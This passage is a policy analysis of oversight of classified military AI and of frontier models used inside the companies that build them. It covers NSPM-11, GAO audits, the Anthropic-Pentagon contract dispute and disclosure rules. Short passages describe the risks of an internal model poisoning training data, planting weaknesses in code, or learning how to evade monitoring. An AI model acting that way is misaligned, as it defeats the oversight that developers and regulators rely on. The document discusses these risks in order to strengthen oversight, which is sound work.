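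The minimum safeguards for high-impact AI resembled the civilian ones, including realistic testing, operator training and monitoring. Agencies were not supposed to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its remaining risks. But they needed an independent review only where practicable, and the public had no general right of appeal.

As under the civilian rules, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard. The officer had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days, according to the full text of the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had to publish the number of waivers every year. The adviser also received a yearly inventory of high-impact uses, which the framework did not require agencies to publish.

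Of the four powers, this regime was strongest on the standard for judging systems. The White House could learn what agencies were using, but the public would learn only how many waivers the agencies had granted and which categories they had added to the lists. Everyone with the power to stop a system worked for the executive branch. Agencies had 180 days to comply, until April 2025, three months after President Trump took office.

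### What replaced it in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The new memorandum orders agencies to adopt AI faster and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". Its text compares with the 2024 framework as follows:

| Subject | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
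|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A human must stay involved in critical actions | No equivalent |
| Surveillance and speech | No tracking of people solely for exercising their rights; no unlawful suppression of speech | No "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance; no censorship or ideological bias |
| Estimates of civilian casualties | Only with rigorous testing and trained oversight | No specific rule |
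| High-impact uses | A definition, a list and minimum safeguards | No such category; a general duty to test, and a policy due within 90 days |
| Records | A yearly inventory for the White House and a public count of waivers | Reporting duties left to the new policy |
| Suppliers | No comparable clause | No power to disable or materially alter a system without government approval; termination for a "pattern of conduct" |
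| Autonomous weapons | Left to the Pentagon directive | The directive rewritten within 90 days and reviewed yearly |

Both documents make commanders and agency heads responsible for how their people use AI, and both require testing and compliance with the Constitution. NSPM-11 has a broader ban on censorship than the framework because it omits the word "unlawfully", but its surveillance clause mostly forbids what other laws or orders already forbid.

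The "pattern of conduct" clause directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. As written, it could apply to a supplier whose AI carried out illegal surveillance, but lawyers expect it to be used mainly against suppliers that restrict what the government may do with their products (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Suppliers are poor overseers because they depend on the customer for money, but their terms of use are among the few limits that someone other than the operator sets on a secret system.

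Agencies can waive this clause of NSPM-11 for up to a year, and must report any waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. These waivers let an agency keep a supplier, whereas those in 2024 let an agency skip a safeguard. The number of 2024 waivers was to be made public, but NSPM-11 does not require a public count.

The memorandum also orders a new policy for AI in national security systems, which is to be as consistent with OMB's civilian rules as is "appropriate". A strict policy could restore most of the safeguards and perhaps improve on them. Until agencies receive it, they have only NSPM-11's general principles, their own internal rules and existing statutes.

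### Favourable and critical readings

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects mainly to the lack of a replacement. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says NSPM-11 promises to respect rights but gives agencies little guidance on how to do so. EPIC also objects to the phrase "American citizens" in the passages on privacy, since constitutional protections also cover many noncitizens. The phrase doesn't remove anyone's rights, because the memorandum separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution, but it could influence the officials who write the detailed rules.

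More favourable readers emphasise the principles. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency (NSA) official, says the government depends on technology it cannot build and is trying to combine speed with safeguards. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change", because both administrations made humans in the chain of command accountable for AI. He doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the policy.

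Horowitz is right about the principle, but most of the 2024 framework consisted of procedures that are now gone. Nguyen also notes that the Biden administration sent advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, whereas NSPM-11 brings testing in-house. The memorandum directs the Pentagon, the NSA and the intelligence director to develop the test methods, and it does not require the testers to be independent of the users.

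Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, treats the testing requirements as a sign of new caution. These requirements are new compared with Trump's earlier orders, but the 2024 framework already required realistic tests and barred agencies from using systems that performed badly. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, also reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds.

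### The missing guidance

The 90-day deadlines for the new AI policy, a classified annex and the rewrite of the autonomous-weapons directive passed on 3 September 2026. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the rewrite as pending in late July. As of early December, there seems to be no public version of the policy or the new directive. Agencies may have missed the deadlines or issued the documents without publishing them.

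The rewrite worries some senators. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the directive keeps a human operator "in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The 2023 text is looser, calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz, who worked on that version, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he expects the military to want reliable weapons.

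Some duties come from statute and do not depend on the memorandum. LawAI, a legal research institute, points to the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which includes a framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill that would write much of the weapons directive into law, create a record of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang was uncertain whether it would pass. A new president cancelled NSM-25 after 19 months by signing a memorandum, but a president would need Congress to repeal a statute.

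## Buying and fielding AI under classification

Governments buy much of their AI from private companies. In its April 2026 study of AI purchases, GAO cited a Stanford estimate that industry produced nearly 90% of notable new models in 2024. The purchase contract is often the first document that sets out what a system must do, how the buyer will test it and what the buyer may use it for. Outsiders can therefore learn about a government AI system from how the government bought it, even when no AI law covers the system, but they learn much less when the contract is classified.

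### What an ordinary purchase exposes

Suppose a civilian agency wants software to sort benefit claims. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which gives outsiders several chances to find out about the system:

1. The agency posts a public notice describing what it wants to buy.
2. Vendors compete, using requirements and selection criteria that the agency has given to all of them.
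3. The agency records the winner and the price in a public database.
4. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, which usually publishes its decision. The agency normally has to pause the contract in the meantime.
5. Anyone can request the contract under the Freedom of Information Act, although the agency can black out trade secrets.
6. Inspectors general and GAO can check what the agency paid for and what it received.

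Even here, the public rarely sees test results, because they usually go to the agency, which seldom publishes them. Agencies also receive some AI without any notice that mentions it. GAO found that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, had bought software for tracking building maintenance and received with it a chatbot it had not requested.

Congress lets some agencies, including the Defense Department, pay for research, prototypes and follow-on production through "other transactions", agreements that mostly fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. These appeal to companies that don't want to set up special accounting systems for the government or that worry about losing their intellectual property. The government gives up some standard protections, such as the right to examine a contractor's costs, unless officials negotiate them into the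 agreement. In July 2025, after GAO had warned that these agreements can reduce accountability and transparency, the Pentagon used them for deals worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies.

An other transaction can be public, and a classified contract can follow the FAR, so the two arrangements remove different things:

| Step | Other transaction | Classified contract |
|---|---|---|
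| Notice | No standard duty to publish one, though agencies often do | The agency can withhold it if any wording would reveal a secret |
| Competition | Required for prototypes as far as practicable | Often limited to companies with security clearances |
| Award | Usually recorded, though GAO has asked for better data | The agency can leave it out of the public database |
| Terms | Negotiated case by case | Standard clauses mostly apply, but the public cannot read the secret parts |
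| Protest | GAO generally considers only whether the agency could use this kind of agreement | Bidders can protest, and cleared lawyers handle the secret material |
| Audit | GAO's access depends partly on the size and terms of the agreement | Cleared auditors can examine it but may have to keep their findings secret |

The long-standing text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation does not excuse an agency from publishing a notice of a purchase just because the purchase involves classified information. Agencies have been replacing that text with a shorter version since 2025. A classified purchase may also face competing bids and review by auditors and congressional committees. Secrecy limits the public most, because people can't request a contract they don't know exists.

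### What buyers struggle to get from vendors

GAO's April study examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, GSA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. They found most of the civilian cases in public inventories and news reports, which an outsider could also have searched. To find the four military cases, they needed a classified list of more than 200 AI activities and help from Pentagon officials.

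Officials at all the agencies GAO consulted reported the same six problems: finding technical experts, securing data rights, contracting quickly, defining requirements, testing, and understanding prices. GAO's sample is too small to represent all federal AI purchases.

To get the technology quickly, the Pentagon first funded Maven, a program that picks out potential targets in imagery for people to assess, without well-defined requirements. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables because the contracts had never specified them. They also struggled to work out which data rights they needed, and still wanted more training after a two-day meeting on the subject.

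Civilian buyers had similar trouble. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to get a planning tool in time, but that contract did not let FEMA require the vendor to test the tool after the award. In another purchase, FEMA did not secure the rights to share a model's damage assessments with state governments. The Army had more leverage and rejected a proposal for targeting software that would have cost about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total.

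These problems limit what an overseer can see. If a contract does not entitle the government to a vendor's test data, even an inspector general with every clearance will not find that data in the government's files. Civilian agencies have the same problems, so classification did not cause them. But state officials and journalists may notice when FEMA buys a poor tool, and few people outside a classified targeting program are in a position to notice a fault in its system.

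Maven also shows that a secret program can improve. Its managers added performance requirements to later contracts and tested several vendors' products under small contracts before committing to larger ones. GAO presented Maven as one of two examples other buyers could learn from. However, none of the four agencies required its officials to record such lessons, though all four agreed to start doing so.

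### GAO's audit of the Pentagon's safeguards

In 2024 a Senate committee asked GAO to examine how the Pentagon was carrying out "Responsible AI", the department's name for its efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy. GAO published its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026. Pentagon officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026. The true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

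GAO surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Each answered questions about one AI use, such as automatic target recognition. These ten uses are less than 3% of the reported total, and GAO warned that the results do not describe the whole department. The answers were also officials' accounts of their own procedures, not outside tests of whether the systems work.

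Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had started to, and that seven had taken steps towards specific oversight activities. The answers about individual systems were less reassuring. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four said their offices had not identified their system's operational risks. Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles.

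The central effort had stalled in places:

- The Responsible AI Division had filled 3 of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026. Officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest while the department was restructuring the office above it.
- By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete.
- The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap that collaboration could have helped with.

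The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

In response to a survey, the Marine Corps said that tools for assessing Responsible AI were not available on classified networks. The Air Force said that vendors' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. If both problems affected the same system, its operators would lack both the usual assessment tools and much of the information they needed to assess it. GAO did not say how often that happens.

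The Responsible AI Division works for the department that runs the systems, so it is not an overseer in the strict sense. It is also meant to speed up adoption by removing policy barriers. It belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. Having one office both promote and check AI may bring safety staff into projects early, but it gives them little independence if a project is unsafe.

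GAO's audit is evidence that an outsider can examine secret programs and publish useful findings. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but GAO gave no completion date. The Pentagon's inspector general had already found in November 2024 that overdue policies had left the AI office's role unclear. An earlier GAO recommendation that the department set a timeline for defining its AI workforce was still open in September 2025.

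### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. He put the department on a "wartime footing" and wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The AI office was to measure how quickly it deployed systems and report its progress every month.

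Hegseth listed testing, certification, security authorization and contracting among the areas where the department had to remove "blockers". A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It can therefore waive the department's own safety policies, but not the laws that establish its independent weapons testers.

The strategy also makes vendors' ability to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release a main criterion for buying AI. This could make testing harder, because evidence about an old model may not hold for its replacement. Hegseth had a serious reason for haste, since an army that fields a useful system late may lose people the system could have protected. But the strategy sets detailed measures of speed and no comparable measures of errors or civilian harm. It also has a classified annex, which outsiders cannot read.

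The strategy calls for vendors' models to be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. One supplier was already resisting that demand.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to keep two limits on military use, while the Pentagon wanted none beyond the law. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) contains a detailed history of the dispute.

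American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using a special version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for this work. By January 2026, the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it had no technical way to enforce its terms or shut down a deployed model.

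In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

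Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose duties also included the Barrier Removal Board and, since August 2025, the AI office. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to a limit. He considered this an "approval role" in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

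A second disagreement arose after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked the conversation to Palantir, a defense software company, and to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael said the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

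On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

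Hegseth signed the formal supply-chain-risk designation on 3 March. Such a designation lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, and officials had previously described supply-chain risks in terms of sabotage by foreign spies and terrorists. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What other companies agreed to

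OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the department saying it would cut ties with Anthropic. In a memo to Anthropic staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about a direct competitor, so his memo is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) also describes plans to put Grok, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, on classified and unclassified military networks.

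Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. Those vendors may have thought the law was protection enough, negotiated other safeguards, or wanted the business. Outsiders would have to compare the full contracts to know. They know Anthropic's terms in fair detail because the company sued and the court published much of the history, but they know far less about the terms under which its competitors' models are entering classified use.

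### The principle on each side

The government holds that elected and appointed officials should control the armed forces. After the Pentagon won in court, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, not to a technology company, according to MeriTalk. Thayer (2026) also argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a commander who depends on a product cannot plan properly if its vendor reserves control over some lawful uses.

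Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said it based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. A manufacturer can reasonably refuse to sell a machine for work that the machine cannot do safely, and that argument fits autonomous weapons well. It fits surveillance less well, because Anthropic objected to that use partly because Claude might be too effective at it under laws written before AI. The company also said that giving up its limits would contradict its values, which a customer could fairly call a policy judgement.

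The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about the uses themselves than their public statements suggested. The radio station WFMD reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have prevented little that the department then planned to do. But "mass surveillance" and "human involvement" can each mean several things, and the contract would have determined whether Anthropic had any say when the department changed its plans or definitions.

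### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing military technology purchases during an active conflict.

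In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin set aside the designation made under section 3252, a procurement law concerning the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued only that it could not trust the company.

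The government's other actions undermined that argument. Officials kept discussing joint work on Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had started using it.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two to one. It applied a 2018 supply-chain security law, which the majority read as covering any person who might "manipulate" a product so that it failed to work as intended, whatever the motive. Anthropic could not alter a deployed model, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion and did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforced its own terms.

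The majority's reasoning could apply to any AI supplier, since they all train new versions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, two judges had also cited AI's unpredictability as a concern. Unpredictability is a good reason to test a model carefully, but it does little to distinguish Anthropic from the companies that replaced it.

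The two rulings conflict less than the results suggest, because they involve different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. The courts did disagree about the government's motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. The D.C. Circuit also held that the lack of advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had later made its case to the department and lost.

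Anthropic therefore remained barred from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. Defense contractors could use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon. On 13 October the company asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought they probably would, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

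### A contract as an outside limit

Anthropic's usage policy set an outside limit on a classified use of AI, but it was a weak form of oversight when judged by the four powers. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon was using Claude, and its policy set a written standard for that use, but the company could not see whether the Pentagon was following it. Anthropic's strongest remedy was to stop supplying new models, and Amodei had offered to help the department move to another vendor if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

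Competition weakens limits of this kind further. A company can restrict only its own product, so the customer can look for a rival with a comparable model and looser terms. Vendors that supply parts of the same targeting system could also each set different rules for it. The supply-chain ruling adds to the pressure. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. The "pattern of conduct" clause in NSPM-11 gives suppliers another reason to comply.

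This doesn't mean the Pentagon should have accepted Anthropic's terms. Nobody elected Amodei, and a different executive might have used the same leverage to demand something foolish. The president is elected, but voters can't easily judge uses of AI that are kept secret from them. Allowing "all lawful uses" also leaves someone to decide what the law allows, and for a classified system the department's own lawyers usually decide first. Where no statute addresses a new use, the remaining limits may be policies that the department can rewrite.

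Congress could set both limits by statute for every supplier and assign someone with access to classified systems to check compliance. During the dispute, Congress mostly just received letters. The law required Hegseth to notify congressional committees of the designation, and he did, but Lin found that his letters did not describe any less drastic measures the department had considered. The Senate committee's bill would put autonomous weapons, one of the two disputed subjects, under rules that neither the department nor a vendor could change alone.

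## AI systems used only inside the companies that build them

An AI company can use a new model for its own research without signing a contract or making a sale, so outsiders may not learn that the model exists. By contrast, when the Pentagon buys a model, it signs a contract that cleared auditors can ask to read.

Internal deployment means using an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the company also releases it. Many AI rules follow product safety law, which assumes danger starts when a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules in the United States and the European Union and found that internal systems could escape scrutiny under all of them.

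### Why a model matters before its release

A developer might finish training a model in March and release it in June, with its engineers using it in between to write software, run experiments and test other models. Customers get a version that refuses dangerous requests, through an interface that limits and records what they do. The engineers may have a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. Some may also be able to rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to other AI systems, so a careless or malicious employee could cause harm with it.

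Companies have sensible reasons to give their employees models that refuse fewer requests. They know who their employees are, and dangerous behaviour is harder to research with a model that keeps refusing.

The model's work also carries over into its successor. If a released chatbot has a flaw, users will probably notice and complain. If an internal model has a flaw and writes training data for the next model, the next one may inherit the flaw before anyone outside has used either. A compromised model could also plant weaknesses in the company's code or poison the training data, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

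Outsiders rely mainly on the companies' own statements to know how much of their work AI does. Amodei said in 2025 that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's code. OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public.

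*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) predicted that companies would release less as their models improved, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research could gain a lead over its competitors by not releasing it. Anthropic's Mythos fits this prediction only in part. Anthropic did hold the model back, but over safety concerns, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

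An internal model has far fewer users than a public one, and most of what it does is probably ordinary programming. It is high-stakes because a rare failure could be severe and could spread through later models, and because the model is worth stealing. Kwon and Casper point out that the strongest protections against theft, such as cutting development computers off from the internet, slow the work down, and competition discourages companies from accepting the delay.

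### Two definitions of internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper use much the same definition. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* rejects the word "exclusively". It counts any model that performs "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining core infrastructure. The two definitions give different answers in some common cases:

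| Case | Exclusive use | Privileged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model writes training code | Included | Included |
| A model already on sale writes training code for its developer | Excluded | Included |
| An unreleased model chooses which posts a social network shows its users | Included | Probably excluded |

The second case is a good reason to drop "exclusively", because otherwise a developer could take a model out of the category by releasing it, even if the model kept doing the same work with the same access. The third case shows that the task-based definition can miss uses outside AI research. Kwon and Casper's examples of consequential internal use include Elon Musk's plan for the model Grok to go through more than 100 million posts and videos a day to match them with users.

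### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper compared the following rules as they stood in January 2026:

- the EU AI Act, read with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers that sign it will comply
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026)
- the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025

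One gap is that the EU Act's scope is unclear and untested for systems that companies use only internally. The Act applies when someone puts a system "into service", which includes supplying it "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this covers a company that uses its own system within the EU. They doubt that the Act's exemption for systems made "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" extends to building commercial models.

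SB 53 and RAISE define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. Both laws also require a large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risks "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" and to review its risk assessments when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so the developer is the first to decide whether it covers, for example, a thousand engineers using a model for a day or a single AI agent with access to the training system for a month. RAISE applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

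The federal bill would place duties on anyone developing advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". But its main penalty is a ban on deploying a model without complying. It defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not affect a company that used its model only internally.

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed laws and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release. The federal bill and both state laws are narrower than those earlier texts because they exclude this broader meaning, although separate duties in the two state laws cover much of what this leaves out.

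Another gap arises because developers assess a system at fixed points while it keeps changing. Released models come in versions because customers need some stability, but a company can retrain an internal model every day, give it new tools or copy it into several variants. The EU Code requires developers to assess risk "along the entire model lifecycle" and to update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially. The developer decides what is material, since it must update a report only if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety case no longer holds. Under SB 53 and RAISE, developers write their own criteria for when a modified model needs a new disclosure. A company could assess a model in January, make a small change every day in February and have a very different model by March, without any single change meeting its criteria.

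Kwon and Casper suggest that a law could require a new assessment when a model shows a particular capability or takes on a particular kind of work, but regulators would depend on the company to report the change. A limit based on the amount of computing power used would be easier to check, but computing power is not a close measure of how dangerous a model is.

Regulators still cannot find out for themselves which internal models exist. The federal bill would give the Energy Department the deepest access of the four, including a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but only "on request", so officials would need to know whom to ask. RAISE partly addresses this by requiring large developers to register with New York's Department of Financial Services every two years, but the register will name the developers and not their internal models. California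 has no register, but it protects employees who work on catastrophic risk when they report concerns, and it requires an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. RAISE has no equivalent protection.

### What regulators receive and who checks it

| Rules | What a regulator receives about internal use | When | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | A general safety framework, reports of serious incidents and possibly a detailed model report | After material changes; incidents within 2 to 15 days | None routinely, though regulators can request more documents |
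| SB 53 | A confidential summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, and reports of critical incidents | Every three months; incidents within 15 days | None |
| RAISE | The same, plus registration | Every three months; incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Federal bill | Code, data and weights | On request | The Energy Department could test the model itself |

California and New York shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In both states the quarterly document is a summary that omits the test data, so an official who reads that a model poses little risk cannot tell whether the company tested it well.

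Kwon and Casper's account of the EU rules seems inconsistent. They cite the Act's Recital 97, which treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the Act would cover most models that companies use internally. But they also say regulators will mostly see only a "high-level description" of a company's safety processes, because detailed model reports are due only when a company places a model on the market. If Recital 97 works as they expect, those reports should also be due for most internally used models. European regulators will see either a model's test results or mainly a policy document, depending on which reading prevails.

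Illinois has gone further than California or New York on verification. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could compare what a company says about internal use with the company's records. How useful this is will depend on whether auditors can examine the models and their activity logs or only the company's paperwork.

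### What companies disclosed in 2026

Some developers publish information about internal use that no regulator has demanded. Anthropic issued a general risk report in February 2026 and one on Mythos Preview in April. The company said staff had used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development, after a 24-hour test for signs of misalignment, meaning aims that its developers did not intend. That is a short time to examine a model that will help to build its successor, but outsiders can criticize it only because Anthropic disclosed it.

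OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents for misalignment and how employees can raise concerns. It also said its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases.

Outside evaluators have checked some of these statements. METR, which tested Anthropic's monitoring system in March, has also reviewed the company's risk reports, using internal documents and answers to its questions. In May 2026 it published the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. The assessment is much stronger evidence than a company's own report, but it again depended on the companies' consent.

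### Four kinds of disclosure

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers report on internal models every 90 days, or sooner if their use changes significantly. It groups the information into four kinds and answers the objections to each:

| Kind | Examples | Possible costs | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; share of computing power | Rivals learn a company's plans and may speed up their own; the tests are expensive | Publish summaries, or tell regulators first and the public later; companies already run such tests for new releases |
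| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work unsupervised; how many changes to the training process an expert reviews | Reveals trade secrets; may show that supervision is light | Publish broad categories and give the details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors its models; whether it has tried to defeat its own safeguards | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could learn how to evade the safeguards | Publish how the company trains its models to behave, and keep the details of monitoring systems for secure review |
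| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; recent incidents | Embarrassment; rivals may use a competitor's weak rules to excuse their own | Keep outside reviews confidential; existing rules already require some of this |

The paper's replies about trade secrets are persuasive, because auditors in other industries routinely handle confidential documents and AI companies already publish similar summaries. Its replies about embarrassment are weaker, because a regulator may still dislike what it reads even if confidential reporting can spare the company bad press. Companies that expect to disclose their problems might also look for them less carefully, a risk noted in the paper.

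The paper argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use a written record against them. That would deter a company that expected to be caught, but a company would run less risk if it understated the abilities of a model that nobody else could test.

For companies that will not accept the whole list, the paper suggests four priorities:

1. the behaviour they watch for and how they would respond to it
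2. how their internal models' capabilities differ from those of their public ones
3. the safeguards on internal models
4. the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews

The last of these may be the most useful, because an auditor could check a percentage against the company's records more easily than a statement like "We take monitoring seriously."

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

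The federal government created its own way of examining new models in Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Three departments run the process: the Treasury, the Pentagon acting through the National Security Agency, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The order gave them 60 days to set up a process with four main steps:

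1. The government develops a classified benchmark that measures AI models' advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA and White House officials.
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

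Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft had a 90-day review period. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise companies that staying out may put them at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

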